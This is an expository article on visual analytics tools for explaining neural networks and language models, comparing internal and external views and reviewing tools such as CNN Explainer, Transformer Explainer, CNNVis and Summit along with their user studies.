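# Visual analytics for explaining neural networks and large language models

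## Two ways of looking at a model: from the inside and from the outside

Visual analytics combines automated calculation with interactive pictures to study large amounts of data. It developed around problems such as analysing climate records and detecting computer network attacks and credit card fraud, where there are millions of data items and nobody knows in advance exactly which pattern to look for. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010), a chapter from a European research project, gives two definitions. The older, broader one is "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive human-machine interfaces". The newer, narrower one requires automated analysis and interactive visualisation to work together so that people can understand very large and complex datasets, and reason and make decisions based on them.

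A neural network can be treated as a dataset, though an unusual one. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by training. Anyone who has the model file can print them all, but the printout would be no use to a reader. Researchers have responded in two main ways, either visualizing quantities inside the model or changing its inputs and studying the outputs. The conclusions a person can draw from a picture depend a good deal on which approach produced it.

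### Compute, display, select, recompute

VisMaster draws the process as a cycle among data, visualisations, computed models of the data, and the user's knowledge. In practice, a program computes a summary and displays it. The user selects some items, filters others out, or changes a setting, then looks again once the program has recomputed. An analyst can start with an algorithm and use the pictures to check and adjust its results, or start by browsing the pictures. Any hypothesis that comes out of browsing still needs to be confirmed by an automated analysis, a step that is easy to skip.

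In 1996 Ben Shneiderman advised designers to give an overview first, then let users zoom and filter, then supply details on demand. With a massive dataset, the overview tends to hide the interesting patterns, and users don't know where to zoom. The chapter's revised advice is therefore "Analyse first, show the important, zoom/filter, analyse further, details on demand". But an algorithm now ranks patterns by importance before anyone has seen the data, so users may never see a pattern that it ranks low.

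Most systems spread the cycle over several coordinated views, which are displays linked so that a selection in one updates the others. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear example built by Google researchers and includes some worked cases. Suppose the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. One panel plots each review as a point, placing reviews close together if the model represents them similarly. Another panel lists the reviews, and a third shows how often the model labels them correctly. When the user selects a cluster of points, the third panel recomputes its scores for those reviews alone.

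In one case, the team tested whether such a classifier copes with negation. They searched the list for the word "not", found 56 reviews, and saw from the scores that the model had labelled all of them correctly. They then edited one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". Removing "not" made the model's prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" in the original sentence made it mildly positive. Each step took seconds and suggested the next one, which is the main attraction of working this way. However, 56 reviews from one dataset and two edits to one sentence are thin evidence about negation in general.

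### The parts of a model

A neural network consists of layers, groups of small calculations that run in sequence, each layer taking the results of an earlier one as its input. The small calculations are units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs x by a number w, its weight for that input, adds up the products with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

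a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the unit's activation. A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero, so many units output zero for a given input. Activations change with every input, so a picture of them describes how the model responded to one input. A picture of the weights describes the model in general, because weights stay fixed once training ends.

Image networks rely on convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The resulting map of activations is called a channel, and "unit" can mean a whole channel in these networks.

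Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current ones are transformers, whose layers alternate between two kinds of calculation. For each token, attention assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and mixes in information from them in those proportions. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token from the first layer to the last. In Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers.

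At the end, the model turns the last position's list into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each score z and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Since the pick usually involves chance, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

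### Where the division comes from

In *ConceptViz*, which presents a tool for finding concepts inside language models, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) sort earlier work into two approaches they call complementary: "internal representation visualization" and "interaction-based external exploration". Internal visualizations, or internal views for short, display a model's structure and computations. Their examples include LSTMVis, which displays the changing internal state of recurrent networks (an older design that processes text one step at a time), and BertViz, which displays attention. External exploration means changing a model's inputs and analysing its outputs, as in PromptIDE, a workbench for trying variations of a prompt, or LMDiff, which compares how two models rank the tokens of the same text.

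A year earlier, Coscia and Endert (2024) made much the same distinction in plainer words in *KnowledgeVIS*, a paper on a tool for fill-in-the-blank prompts. Researchers can visualize a model's internal representations directly or probe the model from the outside. Coscia and Endert preferred the outside approach because researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all, and prompting avoids that question.

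Looking at a model from the outside can still raise questions about the inside. Coscia and Endert want to know which associations a model has learned, and a prompt gives them only indirect evidence. They cite Fabio Petroni and colleagues, who argued that prompting gives a lower bound on what a model has stored. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has the association in some form, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different phrasing.

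Broader surveys of the field include parts of this division but are not organised around it. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) organised the literature by six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. Under "what" it listed mostly things inside the network, such as the architecture, learned weights and individual units, and it put interactive experimentation under "how". This made the inside an object to look at and the outside a technique, so the survey did not prompt readers to compare them.

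In *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2020) grouped 259 papers mainly by stage of work, with 37 on the stage before a model is built, 78 on building it, and 144 on the stage after. They observed that tools in the last group generally leave out the model's inner workings and concentrate on its output, because they serve people who use models rather than develop them. On this account, the choice between inside and outside depends on the audience. That described much of the field fairly in 2020, but it fits less well now that many researchers study language models they had no part in building.

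La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, came closer to the split used here. They examined what users could change in 67 systems, adapting an earlier scheme by Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues. In 37 systems, users could only navigate the view by selecting, zooming or sorting. Another 20 let users edit inputs or create new ones, and 10 let them alter the model's internals, for instance by switching units off or changing attention weights. They also found only six systems that supported verifying a hypothesis as well as exploring, which suggests that the confirmation VisMaster asks for mostly happens outside these systems, if at all.

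This count measures what a user can alter, not what the tool displays, so we can't infer from it how many tools show a model's internals. A system that only lets the user browse might display activations or error rates.

Other ways of dividing the field are better for some purposes. One is to sort systems by user. La Rosa and colleagues found 27 systems for people who design networks, 30 for people who train existing designs on new problems, and only 10 for people with little or no knowledge of deep learning. Another is to sort by task, separating tools for understanding a model from tools for debugging or improving it. In *Visualizing Large Language Models*, Braşoveanu, Scharl and colleagues sort by topic, with headings for prompting, causality, explanation, evaluation and applications.

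The most recent alternative classifies tools by the data they capture from the model. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, define seven kinds of capture point, called listeners. These cover the input data, the training configuration, the model's structure, its learned parameters, its transient state (values that exist only while the model runs), its change over time, and its output results. They applied the scheme to 128 papers from the main visualization conferences between 2010 and 2024. Output results appeared in 93.8% of the papers and input data in 58.6%. Papers on structure and transient state were rarer, and their share had recently declined, yet they received more citations per year than expected for their number.

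A paper can carry several labels, and a tool that displays activations will usually chart accuracy too, so the 93.8% can include papers that also look inside a model. A language model assigned the labels for 82 of the 128 papers. In a test on papers that people had already labelled, it scored 0.848 on this category, where 1 would mean no wrong or missing labels. The sample also excludes everything that AI laboratories and machine learning conferences published, including a lot of the work on model internals. The finding that visualization researchers mostly chart results seems safe, but the recent decline in work on mechanisms may partly reflect where people publish.

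### What access does the tool need?

A practical way to place a tool is to ask what it must obtain from the model in order to draw its pictures.

The least demanding tools need only the model's answers. *Beyond One Output* (2026) is about comparing the range of answers a model generates, which can start from a file of saved responses. Output probabilities add information missing from the text. When Coscia and Endert gave the language model BERT a fill-in-the-blank sentence about one effect of exercising, it filled the blank with "better", at a probability of 0.296. The word alone doesn't show that the model put about 70% of its probability on other words.

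Gradients require more access to the model. A gradient measures how much an output would change if one input number changed very slightly, and computing it means working backwards through the whole network. Showing activations requires a record of what units produced during a run. Hohman and colleagues describe ActiVis, a system for engineers at Facebook that displays such records for single inputs and for user-defined groups of inputs. The tools that require the most access also overwrite activations partway through a run and let the model continue from the altered values. In the tool that Li and colleagues built, the user can strengthen or weaken one pattern in the activations and compare the resulting text.

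| Access needed | What the tool obtains | Example | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The text or label that the model returns | Comparing many answers to one prompt (*Beyond One Output*) | External |
| Output probabilities | The model's probability for each possible word or label | Fill-in-the-blank prompts (Coscia and Endert) | External |
| Gradients | The sensitivity of the output to each part of the input | Heat maps over the words of a review (Tenney and colleagues) | In between |
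| Activations | The numbers that units produce during a run | ActiVis (Hohman and colleagues) | Internal |
| Power to change activations | The output after an edit inside the model | The steering view of ConceptViz (Li and colleagues) | Both |

Anyone who has the model's weights and suitable software can do everything in the table.

Gradients are hard to classify as an inside or outside view. Calculating them requires access to the model's internals, but the resulting heat map shows only the words of the input, coloured by their influence on the output. Google's tool also offers a heat map made by a method called LIME, which needs no gradients. LIME alters the input many times, collects the model's predictions, and fits a simple formula to them. The two maps look much alike on screen, so a user who didn't check the label could easily take them for the same measurement.

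Whole systems can also fall between the two. In the tool that Tenney and colleagues describe, each model comes with a declaration of what it returns, and the tool shows the panels that can use those outputs. If the model returns its internal representations, the user gets the map of points. If it returns only predictions, perhaps because it runs on somebody else's server, the map is missing, but the list, the scores and the editor still work, and the tool supports only external exploration. Li and colleagues say that their system bridges the two paradigms, and the table supports this, since the steering view lets the user edit the model's internals and judge the edit by the text the model produces.

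Applying the test to each view is therefore more informative than applying it to each product. The test is whether the view would still work if the model's owner returned only text.

### Who has which kind of access

The weights of the strongest commercial models are not public, so most people outside the companies can't see activations and can only explore these models from the outside. They send a prompt to the company's server and receive an answer, sometimes with probabilities for a few likely tokens. The company's own staff can look inside, and some publish what they find. Braşoveanu and colleagues include in their survey Anthropic's work on interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Outsiders can study published pictures of this kind, but without the model they can't change something and recompute, which is the next step of the cycle.

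Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can be studied both from the inside and from the outside, which is why so many internal views use them. Li and colleagues worked with Gemma-2-2b and could read the residual stream at each of its 26 layers. Coscia and Endert also had the weights of the models they tested and ran them on their own server. They could have read activations but chose to study predictions. With an open model, a researcher can use both approaches and check whether the results agree.

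Applying a result to a closed model is harder. Suppose an internal view of a small open model shows how it produces some behaviour, and a large commercial model behaves the same way. The commercial model may use the same mechanism or a different one, and an outsider cannot tell which from the matching outputs.

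## Diagrams that show the computation step by step

The most literal way to look inside a network is to draw a forward pass, which is one run from input to output, showing the numbers that go in, what each layer does to them, and the numbers that come out. Most tools that do this are teaching aids built around small, open models. Their diagrams are about as faithful as an internal view can be, because they display the calculation itself. It is less clear how much people learn about a network from seeing its calculations accurately displayed.

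### From a photograph to ten probabilities

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presents a web page where anyone can follow a photograph through a convolutional network. The network, Tiny VGG, is a cut-down version of the image classifier VGGNet. It takes a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels and gives a probability to each of ten classes, including espresso, koala, ladybug and school bus. Its top choice was right for 70.8% of validation images, which were not used to set the weights, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

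Tiny VGG passes the picture through two identical modules. Each module has two convolutional layers of ten units, each followed by a ReLU step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and ends with max pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the width and height of every map. The second module outputs ten 13 by 13 maps, and the network puts their 1,690 numbers in a single row. Each of the ten output units takes a weighted sum of the whole row, and softmax turns the ten sums into probabilities.

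The overview, which opens first, shows all of this at once. Each layer is a column of small heatmaps, one per unit, with 100 heatmaps in total between the photograph's three colour channels and the ten class names. Blue stands for positive activations, red for negative ones and white for zero. Hovering over a heatmap reveals lines to the maps that feed it. Users can pick up some facts just by looking. For example, they can work out roughly what ReLU does because all the red disappears in the ReLU columns.

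### One convolution by hand

When the user clicks a unit in the first convolutional layer, the distant columns fade and a second view opens. In this view, a small square called the kernel slides across the red, green and blue channels and produces a new heatmap for each. Clicking again opens the formula view, which shows the numbers for one position of the kernel. The values below are made up to keep the sums easy.

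| Patch of the red channel | Kernel weights | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.2, 0, 0.9 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.1, 0, 0.9 |
| 0.0, 0.6, 0.8 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.8 |

The nine products add up to 2.3. This kernel gives a high number wherever the picture gets brighter from left to right, as it does here.

But 2.3 is only an intermediate result, which many textbook illustrations skip over. The unit has a separate kernel for each colour channel. Say the green and blue kernels give 0.4 and −0.9 at the same position, and the unit's bias, the constant it always adds, is −0.3. The unit's output there is

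2.3 + 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.5

The second view shows this step as three intermediate heatmaps merging into one. The next column applies ReLU, and since max(0, 1.5) is 1.5, the pixel stays blue. If the red patch had been bright on the left and dark on the right, its products would have added up to −2.3. With the other numbers unchanged, the total would have been −3.1, which ReLU would have changed to 0, turning the pixel white.

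When the user moves the mouse, the square moves and the formula updates, showing nine multiplications at a time. A 3 by 3 square fits into a 64 by 64 picture at 62 × 62 = 3,844 positions. Each of the ten units does 27 multiplications at each position, so the browser carries out slightly more than a million for the first layer alone.

Similar views cover the remaining steps. One shows how the last ten maps unroll into a row, and another links each class's logit to its place in the softmax equation.

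### Testing it on students

Before building the tool, Wang and colleagues interviewed four instructors who had taught convolutional networks and surveyed people who had studied them. Of the 43 people who replied, 19 met the criteria. These 19 most often named the layers' calculations as the hardest part, but the feature they most wanted was a picture of the network's overall structure. Wang and colleagues designed the three linked views to show both the calculations and the structure, and how they connect.

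The team then watched 16 students use the finished tool, one at a time over video. Each student got a five-minute introduction to convolutional networks and a three-minute tour of the tool, then explored it freely while thinking aloud. Average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on every question except whether the tool was easy to understand. Nine of the 16 students praised the transitions between the overview and the detailed views.

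A study like this is good for finding where people get stuck. The sliding square caught students' attention first, but they reported understanding convolution only after reading the captions or opening the formula view. One said, "It is not easy to understand [convolution] using only animation." Wang and colleagues suspect that the animation mainly helps people check an idea they have already formed, but say that testing this would take a controlled experiment.

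The study doesn't show how much the students learned, because they took no test before or after and there was no comparison group with a textbook or a video. The students had also just had a short lesson from the researchers, which might account for some of the understanding they reported. In *CNN 101*, a short paper on the prototype, Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) had planned a stronger study that would randomly assign students to the tool or to conventional materials and quiz them before and after. The later paper leaves quantitative evaluation to future work.

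### The same design for language models

Language models are harder to draw than image networks. The activation maps inside an image network still look something like the input photograph, at least in the early layers, but the list of numbers that a language model computes for each token doesn't form a recognizable picture.

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also gives an overview and shows details on request. Its web page downloads GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and runs it in the browser. The page splits text typed by the user into tokens and draws each token as a coloured band that runs from left to right through the model. The band is wider where the token's list of numbers is longer.

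Clicking on a stage expands it. The embedding view shows how the model looks up a stored list of numbers for each token and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The attention view animates the calculation of the attention weights. A feed-forward layer follows attention, and this sequence repeats in each of the model's 12 blocks. The last view lists the candidates for the next token and shows how the model converts their logits into probabilities.

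This is also where the user can experiment with temperature, a setting T that divides every logit before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax, which gave logits of 2, 1 and 0 the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the leading token, and high temperatures spread it more evenly. In a five-candidate example from Cho and colleagues, "visualize" has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 0.5 and 22% at a much higher temperature.

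The diagram shows that temperature, often described as a creativity control, acts only after the model has computed its logits. Two other settings limit the candidate tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds p.

*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) is aimed at people with no technical background, such as high-school students. It has a simple and a detailed view of text generation, and another pair for training. It plays back recordings of several open models, including Olmo 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, responding to prompts the developers picked. Because it doesn't run a model, it works on a phone with newer models than GPT-2, and in five languages, so a teacher can show how differently a model splits up Czech and English. However, users can't type in their own sentence and see what changes, which is the feature that Transformer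 Explainer's users singled out most often.

The simple generation view shows only the tokens and the probabilities for the next token. A tool could draw it for any model whose owner makes those probabilities available, so it is an external view, even though it looks like the other step-by-step diagrams.

### Do people learn more from them?

Cho and colleagues reported a controlled experiment at the CHI conference in April 2026. They recruited people online who were interested in generative AI but knew little about it, and randomly assigned them to Transformer Explainer, a popular blog post or a popular video series. They trimmed the blog post and videos to the relevant parts. Participants had up to 45 minutes with their material, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. The final sample was 90 people, 30 in each group.

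The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly (about five out of seven), significantly more than either of the other two groups (p = 0.021 for each, one-sided tests). This is decent evidence that the tool teaches the basics better than those two alternatives, at least over an hour.

The study has some limitations. The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for inattention, based partly on questions about the material each had studied. If those questions were harder for one group than another, the groups may no longer have been comparable. The researchers gave no quiz beforehand, so they adjusted for participants' own ratings of their maths and AI knowledge. Two of the three instructors who set the learning objectives and reviewed the quiz were co-authors of the paper. The researchers also didn't test whether the knowledge lasted.

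It is also unclear which part of the tool was responsible for the results. The group did comparatively poorly on the feed-forward block, the one topic with no interactive display of its own, which suggests that interaction matters, but only one question covered that topic. Participants rated a 20-step written guide as the most useful feature. The team had added it after people in an earlier trial complained of not knowing where to look first. Well-organised text might therefore account for much of the result.

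The people who watched the videos rated their understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer group did, but then scored worse on the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding. If so, the good ratings in studies like the one on CNN Explainer are weak evidence of learning.

Most other evaluations rely on ratings. For *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) asked 31 graduate students to compare seven tools, spending five to seven minutes on each. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, where anything over 68 is above average, CNN Explainer scored 65.5 and Transformer Explainer 66.9. Their own tool scored highest, at 81.0. The students already knew how neural networks work and had little time, so the scores are little evidence of how well the two older tools serve beginners, but they show how much a tool's ratings can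 depend on who runs the study and how. For AnimatedLLM, Kasner and Dušek report only that feedback at outreach events was generally positive.

### What exact arithmetic leaves open

Several students who tried CNN Explainer still didn't understand why the network performs certain operations. One asked why it needs ReLU. Another understood how to compute each layer but said, "I don't know why we compute them." Wang and colleagues propose letting users replace ReLU with a function that leaves negative numbers unchanged and see how the predictions change. This would help users understand why neural networks in general are designed with a given type of operation.

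Questions about one particular network are harder to answer with these diagrams. A student uploaded a photograph of a pizza with bell peppers, and Tiny VGG gave a probability of 0.71 to bell pepper and 0.2 to ladybug. The student guessed that a red dot in the picture was responsible for the ladybug probability. CNN Explainer displays every number behind that 0.2, but the ladybug unit alone adds up 1,690 products, and none is labeled as the red dot's contribution. Painting over the dot and running the picture again would have been a better test, but it relies on comparing outputs rather than inspecting the computation.

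A diagram of a forward pass doesn't show what each unit represents, because its heatmaps only show where the unit was active in one photograph. A unit that is active along the rim of a coffee cup might respond to curves, to dark liquid next to white china, or to something that has no name. Telling these apart requires many photographs.

A forward pass also doesn't explain why the weights have the values they do, since it uses them without changing them. A few tools draw the training process as well. In NeuroViz, green pulses carry activations forward through a small network, red pulses carry the error back, and each weight changes when the error reaches it. Sharma and Rawassizadeh demonstrate this with a network that classifies flowers into three species from four measurements. The animation makes a single update easy to follow, but a weight's final value results from a long series of updates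 on many different examples, and watching them one by one doesn't show which examples mattered.

### Why drawing everything stops working

Tiny VGG has 19,920 weights and biases, most of them in the output layer. According to O'Reilly's *Hands-On Image Processing with Python*, the full-size VGG-16 has about 138 million, which is nearly 7,000 times as many.

LLM Visualization, by the software engineer Brendan Bycroft, is a three-dimensional walkthrough of a tiny model that Bycroft's site describes as going "down to every add & multiply". According to Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024), the model has around 85,000 parameters (weights and biases) and only sorts six letters into alphabetical order. The page also draws some larger models to scale. *GPT Visualizations*, a blog post about the page, describes zooming out until GPT-2 small comes into view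 and the first model has shrunk to a dot. GPT-3, from 2020, is over a thousand times larger than GPT-2 small.

The table assumes one pixel per parameter on a 4K screen, which has about 8.3 million pixels. It includes a recent open model that has 16 billion parameters, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | 4K screens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny VGG | 19,920 | 0.002 |
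| Bycroft's letter sorter | about 85,000 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 15 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 17 |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | 1,900 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 21,000 |

Even with more screens, a person would still have to read the numbers. At one per second, reading all the parameters would take five and a half hours for Tiny VGG and almost four years for GPT-2 small.

Drawing activations instead of weights doesn't help much either. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2b has about 60,000 numbers per token across all its layers, so a 1,000-token prompt produces about 60 million, not counting those inside the attention and feed-forward calculations. These values also change from one prompt to the next.

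Transformer Explainer shows only one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at a time. Each head is a separate attention calculation, and each block has 12 of them. Showing one head at a time is sensible for teaching because every block performs the same operations, so a person who understands one block knows the procedure for the rest. However, the first version drew only one head of one block, and instructors told the team that the idea of many blocks and heads stayed abstract until users could browse them.

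The shortcut also assumes that the model in the diagram has the same kinds of parts as the model the user cares about. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it contains many alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token through only a few. It uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token. A diagram of GPT-2 has no step for choosing those blocks.

A diagram of one attention head is not enough to investigate a particular model. The heads all follow the same procedure but have different weights, so the head on the screen may have had little to do with the answer a user wants to explain. A person or an algorithm has to choose which parts of the model to draw, and that choice requires some idea of what the parts respond to.

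## Pictures of what units in image networks respond to

Researchers have two standard ways to find out what a unit responds to. They can collect the photographs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share, or they can generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Both methods are internal views because they require access to the unit's activations. Generating an image also requires gradients.

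Much of the research on these pictures used Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier from the mid-2010s that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its training set, ImageNet, contains about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

### Collecting photographs

To find a unit's activating examples, a program runs every image in a dataset through the network and records how strongly the unit activates for each one. If the unit is a channel, the program can record the average or maximum of its activation map. The average favours images filled with the pattern the channel responds to, while the maximum favours images where that pattern appears strongly in at least one place. The program then sorts the images by this number and displays the top few, often cropped to the patch that produced the high activation.

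These photographs are real inputs, so the unit certainly responds to them. But things in photographs tend to occur together. Dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so a row of dog photographs can't show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face.

### Generating an image

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain the alternative, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. In its general form, the method searches for the image x* that gets the highest score:

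x* = arg maxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for image x. R(x) is the regularization term, a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a photograph, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute the score.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels.
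4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score.
5. Repeat. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps for most of their images.

This method changes the pixels in many small steps along a gradient and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses such steps to change the weights.

The small kernel from the worked example of convolution has columns of weights −1, 0 and 1. With no penalty, each step darkens the left column of the image and brightens the right one until they are fully black and white. The middle column has no effect on the activation, so it remains random noise. Adding a mild penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring pixels turns the middle column grey, because the penalty is lowest halfway between black and white. A viewer might conclude from the resulting smooth ramp that the kernel responds to gradual shading, but the grey comes entirely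 from the penalty.

Deeper units need some such constraint. Without one, the search usually ends in fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that cause a network to misclassify them. They group the remedies into three families:

- Frequency penalties discourage abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They suppress noise, but also genuine edges.
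- Transformation robustness means randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes score well. The team shifted images by up to 16 pixels and rotated them by up to five degrees.
- Learned priors use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the search among realistic pictures. The results are the most photorealistic, but it may be unclear which details came from the network under study and which from the second model.

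A more natural-looking picture is therefore not necessarily a more accurate one.

A single image can also give too narrow an idea of what a unit responds to. One of Olah and colleagues' images contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, adding a term to the score that rewarded differences among them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the common element seemed to be fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

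The pictures for another unit showed cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such units polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues took them as a sign that single units may be the wrong parts of a network to interpret.

### Sorting units into groups

Inception-V1 has thousands of channels, too many to look through one at a time. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes CNNVis, a tool that clusters units before showing any pictures.

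It computes each unit's average activation for each class of image. For unit n and a class c with N images s₁ to s_N, this is

aₙ(c) = [aₙ(s₁) + … + aₙ(s_N)] / N

With ten classes, each unit gets a list of ten averages, and a standard clustering algorithm groups units in the same layer that have similar lists. The tool draws each cluster as a box filled with photograph patches, one per unit, with larger patches for more important units. Users can flip through a unit's top five patches, drag a misplaced unit into another cluster, or replace the patches with a colour-coded table of the averages.

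Lines between the boxes represent the weights that connect clusters in one layer to clusters in the next. CNNVis averages positive and negative weights separately, since a strong positive connection and a strong negative one would otherwise cancel out. It then bundles the strong connections and hides the weak ones.

Clustering units by their class averages can group units that respond to different things. For example, a unit that responds to wheels and one that responds to windscreens might both have high averages for cars and trucks and low ones for animals, so CNNVis would probably put them in the same cluster.

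Liu and colleagues' most persuasive case is a network that stopped improving early in training. The photograph patches weren't much help because the network had learned so little, but the lines showed that most of the weights were negative, and the tables showed clusters of units with zero activation for every class. Negative weights applied to non-negative inputs give negative sums, which ReLU turns into zeros, and a unit that always outputs zero gets no updates.

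The expert then added batch normalization, a step that rescales the sums before they reach ReLU. The network now trained and misclassified only 9.43% of test images. Batch normalization often helps training anyway, so this result doesn't prove the diagnosis, though the zeros were visible in the table. The expert had earlier spent a long time reading printed debugging information before giving up on the problem. Three of the paper's authors belonged to the six-person expert team that helped design the tool, so the team's praise for it is weaker evidence than the repaired network.

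### Hands in the fish class

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is a tool that shows which channels of Inception-V1 tend to be active for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and how those channels feed into each other.

Summit runs all the images of a class through the network and takes the largest activation in each channel. For each image and layer, it marks channels from most to least active until they account for 3% of the layer's total. It then counts the images in the class for which it marked each channel.

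A convolutional channel adds up one map from each channel in the previous layer. Summit uses the largest value in each map to measure that connection's influence. For every image, it records the five most influential inputs to each channel, then counts how often each input appears across the class.

The result is a graph with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections. To reduce it, Hohman and colleagues use Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google used to rank web pages. It gives high scores to channels that are often active for the class and strongly connected to other high-scoring channels. Summit keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer and draws each one as a feature visualization, with lines for the main influences. Hovering over a channel shows ten photograph patches that activate it. Hohman and colleagues call this an attribution graph,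 a term that later researchers also use for diagrams of how a model produced a single answer.

Their main example is the tench, a yellow-brown freshwater fish that Inception-V1 classifies accurately. The early layers of its graph contain no channels for fish or water, but many that seem to respond to fingers, hands and people. Channels for fish and scales first appear in a middle layer, and they cover only the fish's body, not its eyes, face or fins. One channel's patches show hands holding fish. The team then found that most of the training photographs of tench show a person holding one up. For comparison, they chose the lionfish, whose venomous spines discourage people from picking it up, and found no people channels in its graph.

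The pictures were useful here because the graph suggested an odd feature of the dataset, and looking at the dataset confirmed it. Hohman and colleagues also conclude that the network uses people detectors to represent the tench, but the graph is weaker evidence for that. A photograph of a person holding a fish will activate any hand channels the network has, whether or not those channels raise the probability of "tench". The graph also stops at the last convolutional layer, so it leaves out the weights that produce the class scores.

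Summit provided evidence that frequent activation isn't the same as importance. The team found five channels that were highly active for every class they checked, including one that responded to the edge of the image frame. These channels had appeared important in many classes, so the team removed them and recomputed all the graphs. Someone could test the claim about the tench by covering the hands in the photographs and seeing how far the probability falls, or by trying photographs of tench in water.

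Hohman and colleagues showed Summit to researchers in industry and government laboratories and planned longer trials, but they did not run a controlled study with users.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

A picture that explains a unit should help people guess how the unit responds to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to test this on people, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

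Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. One photograph was from the top of the channel's range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible. Guessing would give 50%. Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images were synthetic, made by Olah and colleagues' method, and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster.

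A second experiment with 23 people gave a larger gap, 72% against 91%. People familiar with image networks did no better than others. Channels hand-picked as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference could be due to chance, so cherry-picked illustrations don't seem to be the main problem.

The test images were photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that people want to understand how networks treat natural images. That seems fair for most purposes, but it leaves open whether synthetic images are better at separating causes from coincidences, as Olah and colleagues had claimed.

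Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of the image. They placed the patch to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that the unit responded to a dog's eye, not its face, should have done this well.

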